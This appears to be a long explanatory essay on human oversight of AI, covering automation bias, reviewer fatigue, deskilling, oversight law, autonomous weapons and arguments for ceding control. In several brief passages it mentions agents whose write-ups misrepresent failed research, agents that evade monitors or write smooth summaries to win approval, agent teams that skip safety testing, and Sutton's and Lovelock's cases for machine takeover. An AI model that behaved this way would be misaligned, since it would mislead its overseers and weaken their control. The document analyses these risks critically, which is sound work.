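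Watching a system is a poor way to stay ready to intervene. Bainbridge cites experiments by Norman Mackworth, who found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators log readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without taking them in.

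Another of her ironies applies especially well to AI. A company often installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. The computer is too fast, and weighs too many factors at once, for a person to check whether it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement the company thought wasn't good enough.

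Bainbridge drew on other people's experiments, and a chemical plant differs from an AI agent in ways that could matter. Unlike a plant, an agent can explain in words what it is doing, but the explanation may be wrong. And when an agent writes code or letters, the operator has no normal reading, such as a temperature, to check it against.

### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic has since tested people on a very similar job, approving commands before Claude Code runs them. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid professional testers worked with the agent and, partway through each session, saw a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The reviewer in the earlier sampling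 example read 30 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions. If that reviewer recognised bad actions at the average rate in this test, they would catch one on about 4 per cent of days instead of 26 per cent.

The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic was also replacing these requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. Its figures from real use are more ambiguous. Users approve 97 per cent of requests, but most requests are probably harmless, so this alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposes, perhaps because people pay more attention when a question comes up rarely and the answer affects what they will get. But a user who rejects a plan may just want something different, so the 39 per cent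 doesn't show that users would spot a dangerous plan.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) conclude that developers aim to supervise agents efficiently rather than perfectly. They interviewed 17 developers, most of whom had been programming for at least seven years. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started work, by configuring it and planning with it. They then watched it work and reviewed the results. They found agent-written code difficult to review, so they took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct if it passed its tests. The sample is narrow, since 12 of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, but less experienced users elsewhere are unlikely to be more thorough.

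These shortcuts are reasonable up to a point, since nobody can read everything and tests catch many mistakes. They work less well when the agent produces the evidence. In Epoch AI's test, for example, a reviewer who read only the agents' write-ups would have thought the research had succeeded.

### Automation bias

Fatigue is only part of the problem. People also tend to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should overrule it, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Each came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning,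 gives the results:

| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. The system was fake and probably made far more mistakes than a hospital would accept, so the figures don't apply directly to practice. But rarer mistakes might be even easier to miss, because radiologists would have less reason to watch for them.

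Recent evidence suggests the bias persists with newer AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians followed a language model's diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong.

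In another experiment, 223 health professionals made much less accurate diagnoses when an AI gave them wrong advice than when they worked without it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. That review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its answer is harder to check. Those are often the cases in which a second opinion would be most useful. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help, and sometimes they make people trust a wrong answer more.

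People don't simply go along with the machine in every study. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients in which physicians who had help from a chatbot don't seem to have copied its assessments. The researchers trained a program to tell these physicians' notes from those of colleagues who had worked without the chatbot, and the program did little better than chance. But comparing notes can't show whether the physicians would have caught a serious mistake.

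### Does overruling an AI improve the results?

Letting a person overrule an AI makes decisions more accurate only if the person corrects more mistakes than they introduce. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined this using 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two together, drawn from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

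The differences here are in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). They did worse mainly in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than whichever was better alone (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 such measurements and the gain could be due to chance.

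The results also depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task on their own. In one set of experiments, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. With pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to distrust the AI. People who can't recognise a fake review have no good way of knowing when the AI has missed one.

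Another reason a reviewer adds less as AI improves is that there are fewer mistakes to fix and more right answers to spoil. For example, a reviewer might correct half of an AI's mistakes but wrongly change 1 in 15 of its right answers. If the AI gets 60 cases out of 100 right, the reviewer fixes 20 and spoils 4, which raises the score to 76. If a better AI gets 90 right, the same reviewer fixes 5 and spoils 6, which lowers the score to 89.

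Such a reviewer may still be worth having, because some mistakes are much worse than others. Wrongly refusing an agent's command might waste a minute, while wrongly approving one could destroy a company's records. An experiment that counts every error equally won't measure this difference. Another reason to keep a person in charge, besides accuracy, is that the person may want something different from what the AI is trying to achieve.

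Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a trial, published in 2024, that tested 50 physicians with a large language model. The median score on written cases was 76 per cent for physicians who could consult the model and 74 per cent for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Here the physicians seem to have made too little use of good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. Supervisors have to avoid both errors, and telling them to be more sceptical of AI would reduce automation bias but might lead them to ignore more good advice.

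### Do supervisors lose their skill?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for the loss of skill that Bainbridge had warned about in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors find more of them with help from AI. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it regularly. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent, as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or very large.

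The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* mentions this limit and adds that the doctors were all experienced, so beginners might respond differently. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but if doctors tended to use AI for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find.

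A three-year study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies found no such decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept getting better at it without AI, and the others stayed about the same. This study was also observational and took place at a single centre. Only half the examination rooms there had AI, so doctors probably had regular practice without it. That might explain why they kept their skill, though neither study tested this.

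Even if doctors lose some skill, their patients may be better off as long as the AI is working. The best evidence for this is *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

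Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of women without cancer got the all-clear, so false alarms were no more common with AI, according to epocrates. Cancers came to light between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it (HealthDay, 2026), but that difference could be due to chance.

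The trial measured how radiologists did with AI, not how they would do if it failed, so it doesn't contradict the colonoscopy study. It also doesn't show how well they caught the AI's mistakes. But it shows that people and AI can do better together than people alone in a real screening programme, at least when the division of work is well thought out. The AI directed attention to the scans that needed it most, and every scan was still read by at least one radiologist.

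Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are more pessimistic about agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who supervise AI for long periods lose the attention and expertise that supervision requires. They add that training could make this worse. If developers train agents to win users' approval, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, agents will learn to write smooth summaries that users check even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop but don't show that it is happening.

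They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas a user of an agent has to authorise actions partway through a long plan. This is a good reason to think that adapting will be harder, but not that people will fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often than beginners do, which may be an early sign of adaptation.

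### Who is responsible in a team of agents?

A person supervising a team of agents can't follow all of them, and might hope that they will catch one another's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers, on the same job. Each had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told that the software should catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

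The researchers had made sure that no software could meet both goals. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to treat 95 per cent of the sepsis cases, and this alone brought the average cost to $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide how many missed cases to accept for the sake of the budget.

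With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team of agents than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the two least capable models. But when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't safely predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

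Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Each programmer agent had its own part of the software to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished product, notice that it would harm patients, and try to fix it if they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but much less of the gap in the news task. People usually want an agent to keep to its assigned part, so the agents weren't malfunctioning in any obvious way.

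Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, reviews of one another's work and an instruction that made every programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one programmer became the safety lead, with permission to change any part of the software. This brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task, though on the news task one model still fell 8 points short.

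All the agents ran on Anthropic's models, and the safety lead was an AI, so the study doesn't show how well a human lead would do. But its findings fit Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a weapon whose programmers and commanders each leave it to the other to make sure the weapon is used safely. Bainbridge similarly wrote in 1983 that a person needs to know which tasks the computer is handling.

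*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### What makes supervision work?

Together, these studies suggest that a good supervisor needs time, feedback, independent information, retained skill and the authority to refuse, though none of them tested all five.

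Supervisors need enough time to understand what they are judging. When a failure would happen too fast for that, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response. If that wasn't possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower work, a few large decisions are probably easier to judge than a stream of small ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent should finish a sensible unit of work and then present all the changes together. Actions that can't be undone, such as sending a payment, still need approval beforehand.

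Feedback is harder to arrange. Someone who approves a harmless-looking command may never hear that it deleted a file. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, as some airport scanners occasionally show staff a fake image of a weapon. Bainbridge thought that making a computer fail more often to keep people alert would be a mistake, because they would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this risk by telling reviewers that an error was planted as soon as they respond to it, so that they don't blame the agent.

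A reviewer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent, such as a raw log of its actions. Reviewers can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which this reduced overreliance, but people preferred designs that didn't require it. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. If people see the AI's answer first and adopt it, they will repeat its mistakes and lose much of this advantage.

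People have to use a skill to keep it. Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator if their managers rejected that idea. She added that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. That spending would offset some of what a company hoped to save on staff by automating.

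Reviewers' authority to refuse depends on what their employer permits and rewards, as well as on having the technical means. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Those operators could overrule the machine but weren't supposed to. A company may instead tell an office worker to refuse an agent's bad work, but also judge that worker by how much gets done. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved. A company can check whether its reviewers have this authority by looking at what has happened to the ones who refuse most often.

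## Can law and institutions keep people in charge?

An employer that penalises reviewers for rejecting an agent's bad work has little reason to stop unless someone forces it to. A law can do that, and treaties, outside inspectors, elections and professional rules can put pressure on whole industries. These measures differ in whether they protect people's power to set a system's goals, correct it or stop it, and in whether they cover a whole socio-technical system or only one product in it.

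### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a detailed rule on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps employers choose between job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, begins with a general duty to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.

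The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can build them in. It can also specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

The provider then has to supply the system in a form that enables the reviewer to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose an employer uses software to rank applicants and a recruiter oversees it:

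| What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean for the recruiter | Power it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that the software handles career breaks badly | Correcting |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a low score may be wrong | Correcting |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 70 is a rank or a probability | Correcting |
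| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone whom the software ranked last | Correcting |
| Interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts safely | Suspend the ranking and read applications by hand | Stopping |

Nothing in the list lets the recruiter change the software's criteria, which the provider and the employer set. That is normal in a workplace, but it means Article 14 gives the reviewer control over the software's results and not its goals.

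Even that control may be limited. If the software ranks 1,000 applicants and the recruiter only has time to read the top 50, she can overrule any ranking, but she will never see most of the people it wrongly ranked low. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting little emphasis on the responsibilities of human overseers. Article 26 of the final Act partly addresses this by requiring deployers to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A strict regulator could decide that this support includes giving reviewers enough time to do the job.

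Article 14 adds a duty for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each independently caught half of all false matches, only a quarter would get past both, but the second person adds much less if the same lookalikes fool them both. A large exemption covers policing, migration, border control and asylum where the duty would be disproportionate under EU or national law, and those are the uses in which a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom.

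None of this binds anyone yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A grace period also generally exempts systems already on the market from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using old ranking software for years without its provider ever having to meet Article 14.

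The rule also applies to each product separately. Software that sets timber prices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If it were, Alder's owner would get a stop button for her own agent, which she already has, but no control over what it and Birch's agent do together.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed officials' discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

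An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an official approve each one without checking it. Relying on officials' discretion assumes that they can tell when the software is wrong, and most of the evidence on reviewers suggests that they often can't. Green also cites research in which automation bias persisted after people had been trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output, so a duty to help them "remain aware" of that bias may not do much. None of the seven policies defined meaningful involvement.

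Green argues that oversight rules are harmful as well as useless. If such a rule leads everyone to believe that a person will catch the errors, an agency can adopt software that nobody would trust by itself.

Green's main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court knew that the program could be wrong and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without COMPAS. Green points out that this reasoning makes no sense as a general rule. COMPAS can only improve sentences by changing some of them, so judges would have no reason to look at it if it could never change one.

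Oversight can also shift blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false match from facial recognition software. The three companies behind the software blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who cited "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had since been disciplined. Yet the chief had also admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders, not the detective, had chosen to use it.

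With an error rate like that, even an excellent reviewer would not have been much protection. Out of 100 matches, a reviewer who approved every true match and caught 90 per cent of the false ones would approve the 4 true ones and about 10 false ones. Roughly 70 per cent of the approved matches would still be wrong.

Some of Green's evidence counts against this argument. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers overrode many of the errors made by a program that scores families for risk. And a detective who arrests someone on the strength of a bad match has done a bad job, no matter who bought the software. But the main point still holds, because requiring a person at the end of a process doesn't settle whether the process should exist.

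### Justifying a system before anyone uses it

Green doesn't want to remove the reviewers. He wants agencies to make their case first, in two stages.

In the first stage, the agency would write a report on whether it should use the algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software was. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needed and how reliable the algorithm had proved in tests. A reliable algorithm could make most routine decisions. People would decide alone when a decision needed judgement and the algorithm was unreliable. They would also decide alone in mixed cases, unless experiments showed that the algorithm helped them.

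If the plan involved human reviewers, the agency would have to show that they could do the job by running experiments, first on volunteers and then on the officials themselves. It would keep checking after the system was in use.

In the second stage, the agency would publish the report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has required something similar for surveillance technology since 2018. City departments must report on how they would use the technology, discuss the report at an open meeting and get the city council's approval.

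Experiments that test people and AI together are feasible. The Swedish mammography trial did this with radiologists, so a hospital that copies the arrangement has evidence that it works. Article 14 doesn't expressly require such a test, although regulators could argue that nobody can call oversight "effective" without one.

Unlike Article 14, Green's proposal also gives a council a say in what the agency is trying to do, since the council can refuse an algorithm. If something goes wrong, the council can hold the agency's leaders to their own written reasons. But a council can approve a bad system because it is cheap or popular. The proposal also covers only government systems, reviewed one at a time, so it wouldn't deal with Alder's and Birch's pricing agents.

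### Human control of weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments have discussed them for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. This gives any state that wants to block progress a *de facto* veto, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The convention's members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

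The talks made progress in 2026. On 4 September the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to its chair's statement in a UN transcript. News agencies described the agreed text as a definition of these weapons and a first step towards possible treaty talks (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). By then 76 states, including more than half of the convention's members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). On 29 October a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for moving to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

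Under the consensus rule, those numbers didn't decide the matter. The Peruvian diplomat who chaired the relevant committee had proposed that states complete a draft protocol by 2028. The review conference ended early on Saturday, 21 November, after a night of negotiations (Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reproduces the first reports). Members agreed only to work on an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide afterwards whether it is binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* shows how many governments had wanted more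 or were at least open to it.

The parties disagree about whether new law is needed. Everyone accepts that the existing laws of war apply. Russia and the United States argue that these are enough, while other states see a gap because the laws place duties on states and individuals, not on machines (Al-Monitor, 2026). The expert group's December 2025 draft (CCW GGE, 2025) mostly applies existing principles to the new weapons. For example, it prohibits using them to attack civilians and directs states not to acquire any that can't comply with the laws of war, apart from the few they need for training and developing countermeasures.

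The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and countries have long argued over the word "control". In 2025 Britain, Germany, Brazil and Australia were among those who supported the phrase, while Austria and Belgium wanted to add "meaningful", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase, which Russia called subjective. In March 2026 the American delegation rejected "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, the peace organisation WILPF reports. The final report kept references to control, but Turkey said for the record that it doesn't think they create any new legal standard or require constant, direct control of a weapon, according to another UN transcript.

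The choice of words could matter a good deal in practice. Suppose a commander launches a drone that will search a valley for tanks for six hours. If the law requires good faith and care, she has arguably done enough once she has honestly checked that no civilians are there. If it requires control, she may also need a way to call the drone back when a column of refugees enters the valley in the fourth hour, or a drone that can't stay up for six hours. Turkey is right that control needn't be constant, since limits set in advance can be a form of it. But control depends on what the commander can still do about the weapon, not just on how carefully she acted.

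States that want a binding treaty could negotiate one without the countries that object, as states did for landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, and in 2025 five European countries that border Russia announced they were leaving it. Dafoe's account of competition would predict this. Countries that stayed out of the CFC treaty lost much of their market, but staying out of a weapons treaty can look like an advantage. Even strict rules on individual weapons wouldn't cover what happens when two armies' weapons react to each other faster than either command can follow.

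### Outsiders inside the AI companies

No treaty limits the companies that train the most capable models, but two of them have recently given outsiders access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, the nonprofit that assessed its research speed, much the same access as employees. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

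OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

This is an improvement on having companies report on themselves. An insider might see how staff used a model during development or which warnings they ignored, while an evaluator who can only test the finished model can't.

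How much the public learns will depend on the redactions. Anthropic's cuts to METR's October assessment are not an encouraging precedent. Delays matter too, because these companies release new models every few months, and a report that appears after a release can no longer affect the decision to release.

The comparison with bank examiners also makes the arrangement seem stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or, in extreme cases, close it. METR's staff can write a report, but they cannot set Anthropic's goals, correct its models or stop a training run. They protect the information that somebody with those powers would need. Anthropic also let them in voluntarily and could presumably choose not to.

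METR now has people at both companies, which could help it notice problems they share. It still can't do anything about the race between them. If an evaluator persuaded one company to slow down for safety, the other would gain.

### The Paris Call

Common limits would help with that problem, because a company loses less by keeping to a limit if its rivals have to keep to it too. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. It therefore covers many more parties than an agreement between one company and its evaluators. But the signatories promise only outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, with no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it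 lacks teeth* (2026).

The shared alerts could help people correct systems. If one company finds that its agents have learned to evade a monitor, the others can check their own agents for the same behavior the next day. The alerts are the only part of the Call that concerns several developers at once.

The Paris Call's other commitments are hard to break and therefore hard to enforce. For example, a company can decide that outside testing isn't appropriate and still keep its promise. The CFC treaty also started out weak, but it had a numerical target and a timetable that governments could tighten. The Paris Call has neither. It would also need more signatories, because the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed.

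### AI in the 2026 midterms

Governments can compel companies to act more easily when voters want them to. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and take control in January 2027.

According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the election probably wasn't a public vote on AI. Someone who voted for a Democrat may have been thinking about prices or the president. Ballot measures are much better evidence of what voters think about an issue because each one asks a single question.

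The election may change AI policy anyway. Transformer reports that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups that favour safety rules did well, and it considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before. This is weak evidence against Kulveit and colleagues' fear that companies profiting from automation will simply buy the rules they want. It is weak because, in a landslide, any group that had backed many of the losers would have done poorly, whatever it stood for. Still, politicians who believe that voters are worried about AI have a reason to act, even if they don't know exactly why they won.

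New laws would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Congress can hold hearings without either. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies, expects hearings and subpoenas. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents it would have redacted for an evaluator.

Elections come closest of all the measures here to protecting people's power to set goals, and they are the only one that could change a whole system. A legislature can change competition law, taxes, liability and the rules for power grids together, which neither a reviewer nor an evaluator can do. But voters choose between two candidates, and that one choice has to express their opinion on every issue. Whether their votes affect something as specific as the price of timber depends on what the people they elect do next.

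### Making authors explain their proofs

Some institutions are setting their own rules without waiting for legislators, including STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, which has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors and reviewers may still use AI, but nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission must be public, name its authors and come with a video in which one of them explains the work.

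The rules place requirements on the person, not the machine. The video helps secure what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing, because it identifies someone who understands the result and takes responsibility for it. This matters even when a proof is correct and a computer has checked it. If nobody in a field understood its new theorems, the field could keep producing them, but its members would have trouble deciding which problems to work on next.

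An author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, but they would probably have to learn a fair amount of the mathematics to present it to colleagues without embarrassment, which is what the committee wants.

The rules haven't kept the number of submissions down. The two previous conferences drew about 800 submissions, according to the committee, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. The number might have been higher without the limit of five. Reviewers now have about twice as much to read, and since they may use AI, they could lack some of the understanding that the rules require of authors.

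One conference also can't do much about why people submit so many papers. Researchers need them to get jobs, and those who don't get into STOC can send their work elsewhere. A group of theory faculty, described by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow in *How Will We Judge?* (2026), is therefore urging hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them. If enough departments did this, a tenth paper that its author can't explain wouldn't help its author get a job, whether it appeared at STOC or elsewhere.

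## Should humans stay in control, and what do people want and expect?

Laws, treaties and workplace rules that keep people in charge of AI are worth the effort only if people ought to be in charge. Calling a loss of control a "concern" assumes that they ought to be, but several writers think a handover to machines would be acceptable or even good.

### Would intelligent machines need people?

The British scientist James Lovelock is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth fit for life. In 2019, he published *Novacene*, an optimistic book about machines taking over.

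Lovelock (2020), in *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*, an essay adapted from the book, predicts that artificial intelligences will soon design and build themselves and become thousands, then millions, of times more intelligent than people. He calls them cyborgs, although they would contain no flesh. He thinks people needn't fear them. The sun is slowly getting hotter, and too much heat would harm cyborgs as well as people. He expects cyborgs to keep living things, including people, alive because they help cool the Earth. In a Science Focus interview, *James Lovelock*, he says self-interest would oblige cyborgs to help keep the planet cool.

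In Lovelock's account, people would be no more in charge of cyborgs than a pet is of its owner. Cyborgs would think so fast that people would seem to them much as plants seem to us, and cyborg scientists might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens in London exhibits plants. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia*, Bryan Appleyard, the journalist who helped write the book, says that people would be "inferiors" but could take comfort in having made a new era of consciousness possible.

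The weak step is "including people", as Lovelock's own computer model, Daisyworld, helps to show. It simulates a planet whose sun gets hotter and cooler, and whose only inhabitants are black and white daisies. When the planet warms, white daisies spread and cool it by reflecting sunlight. When it gets too cold, black daisies spread and warm it. The temperature stays roughly constant without any people. On the real Earth, people are currently adding to the heat. A machine with the goal of keeping the planet cool would have a reason to protect forests and plankton, but that goal might be easier to meet with fewer people.

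The sun also brightens by only about 1 per cent every 100 million years, so a machine making plans for the next century could ignore the change. Lovelock himself says cyborgs would need living things "initially at least". The cyborgs might later find another way to cool the Earth, such as sunshades in orbit.

Even machines that needed people might treat them badly, as slaveholders treated the people they depended on. A shared need for a cool planet supports only the much weaker conclusion that machines would have some reason not to wreck the climate.

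### Machines as heirs

Other writers welcome the handover without assuming that machines would need anyone. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future robots humanity's "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of AI systems that learn by trial and error, has a more explicit argument, which he gave in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
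2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

He concludes that power will inevitably pass to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented.

The fourth step needs more support than Sutton gives it. The most intelligent people don't run most countries, and physicists usually work for politicians. Intelligence helps people gain power, but so do armies, property and the law. Even if the first step is right, countries can still agree on a particular technology, as they did on CFCs. But rivalry makes agreement harder to reach on AI than on CFCs, which makes Sutton's conclusion more plausible.

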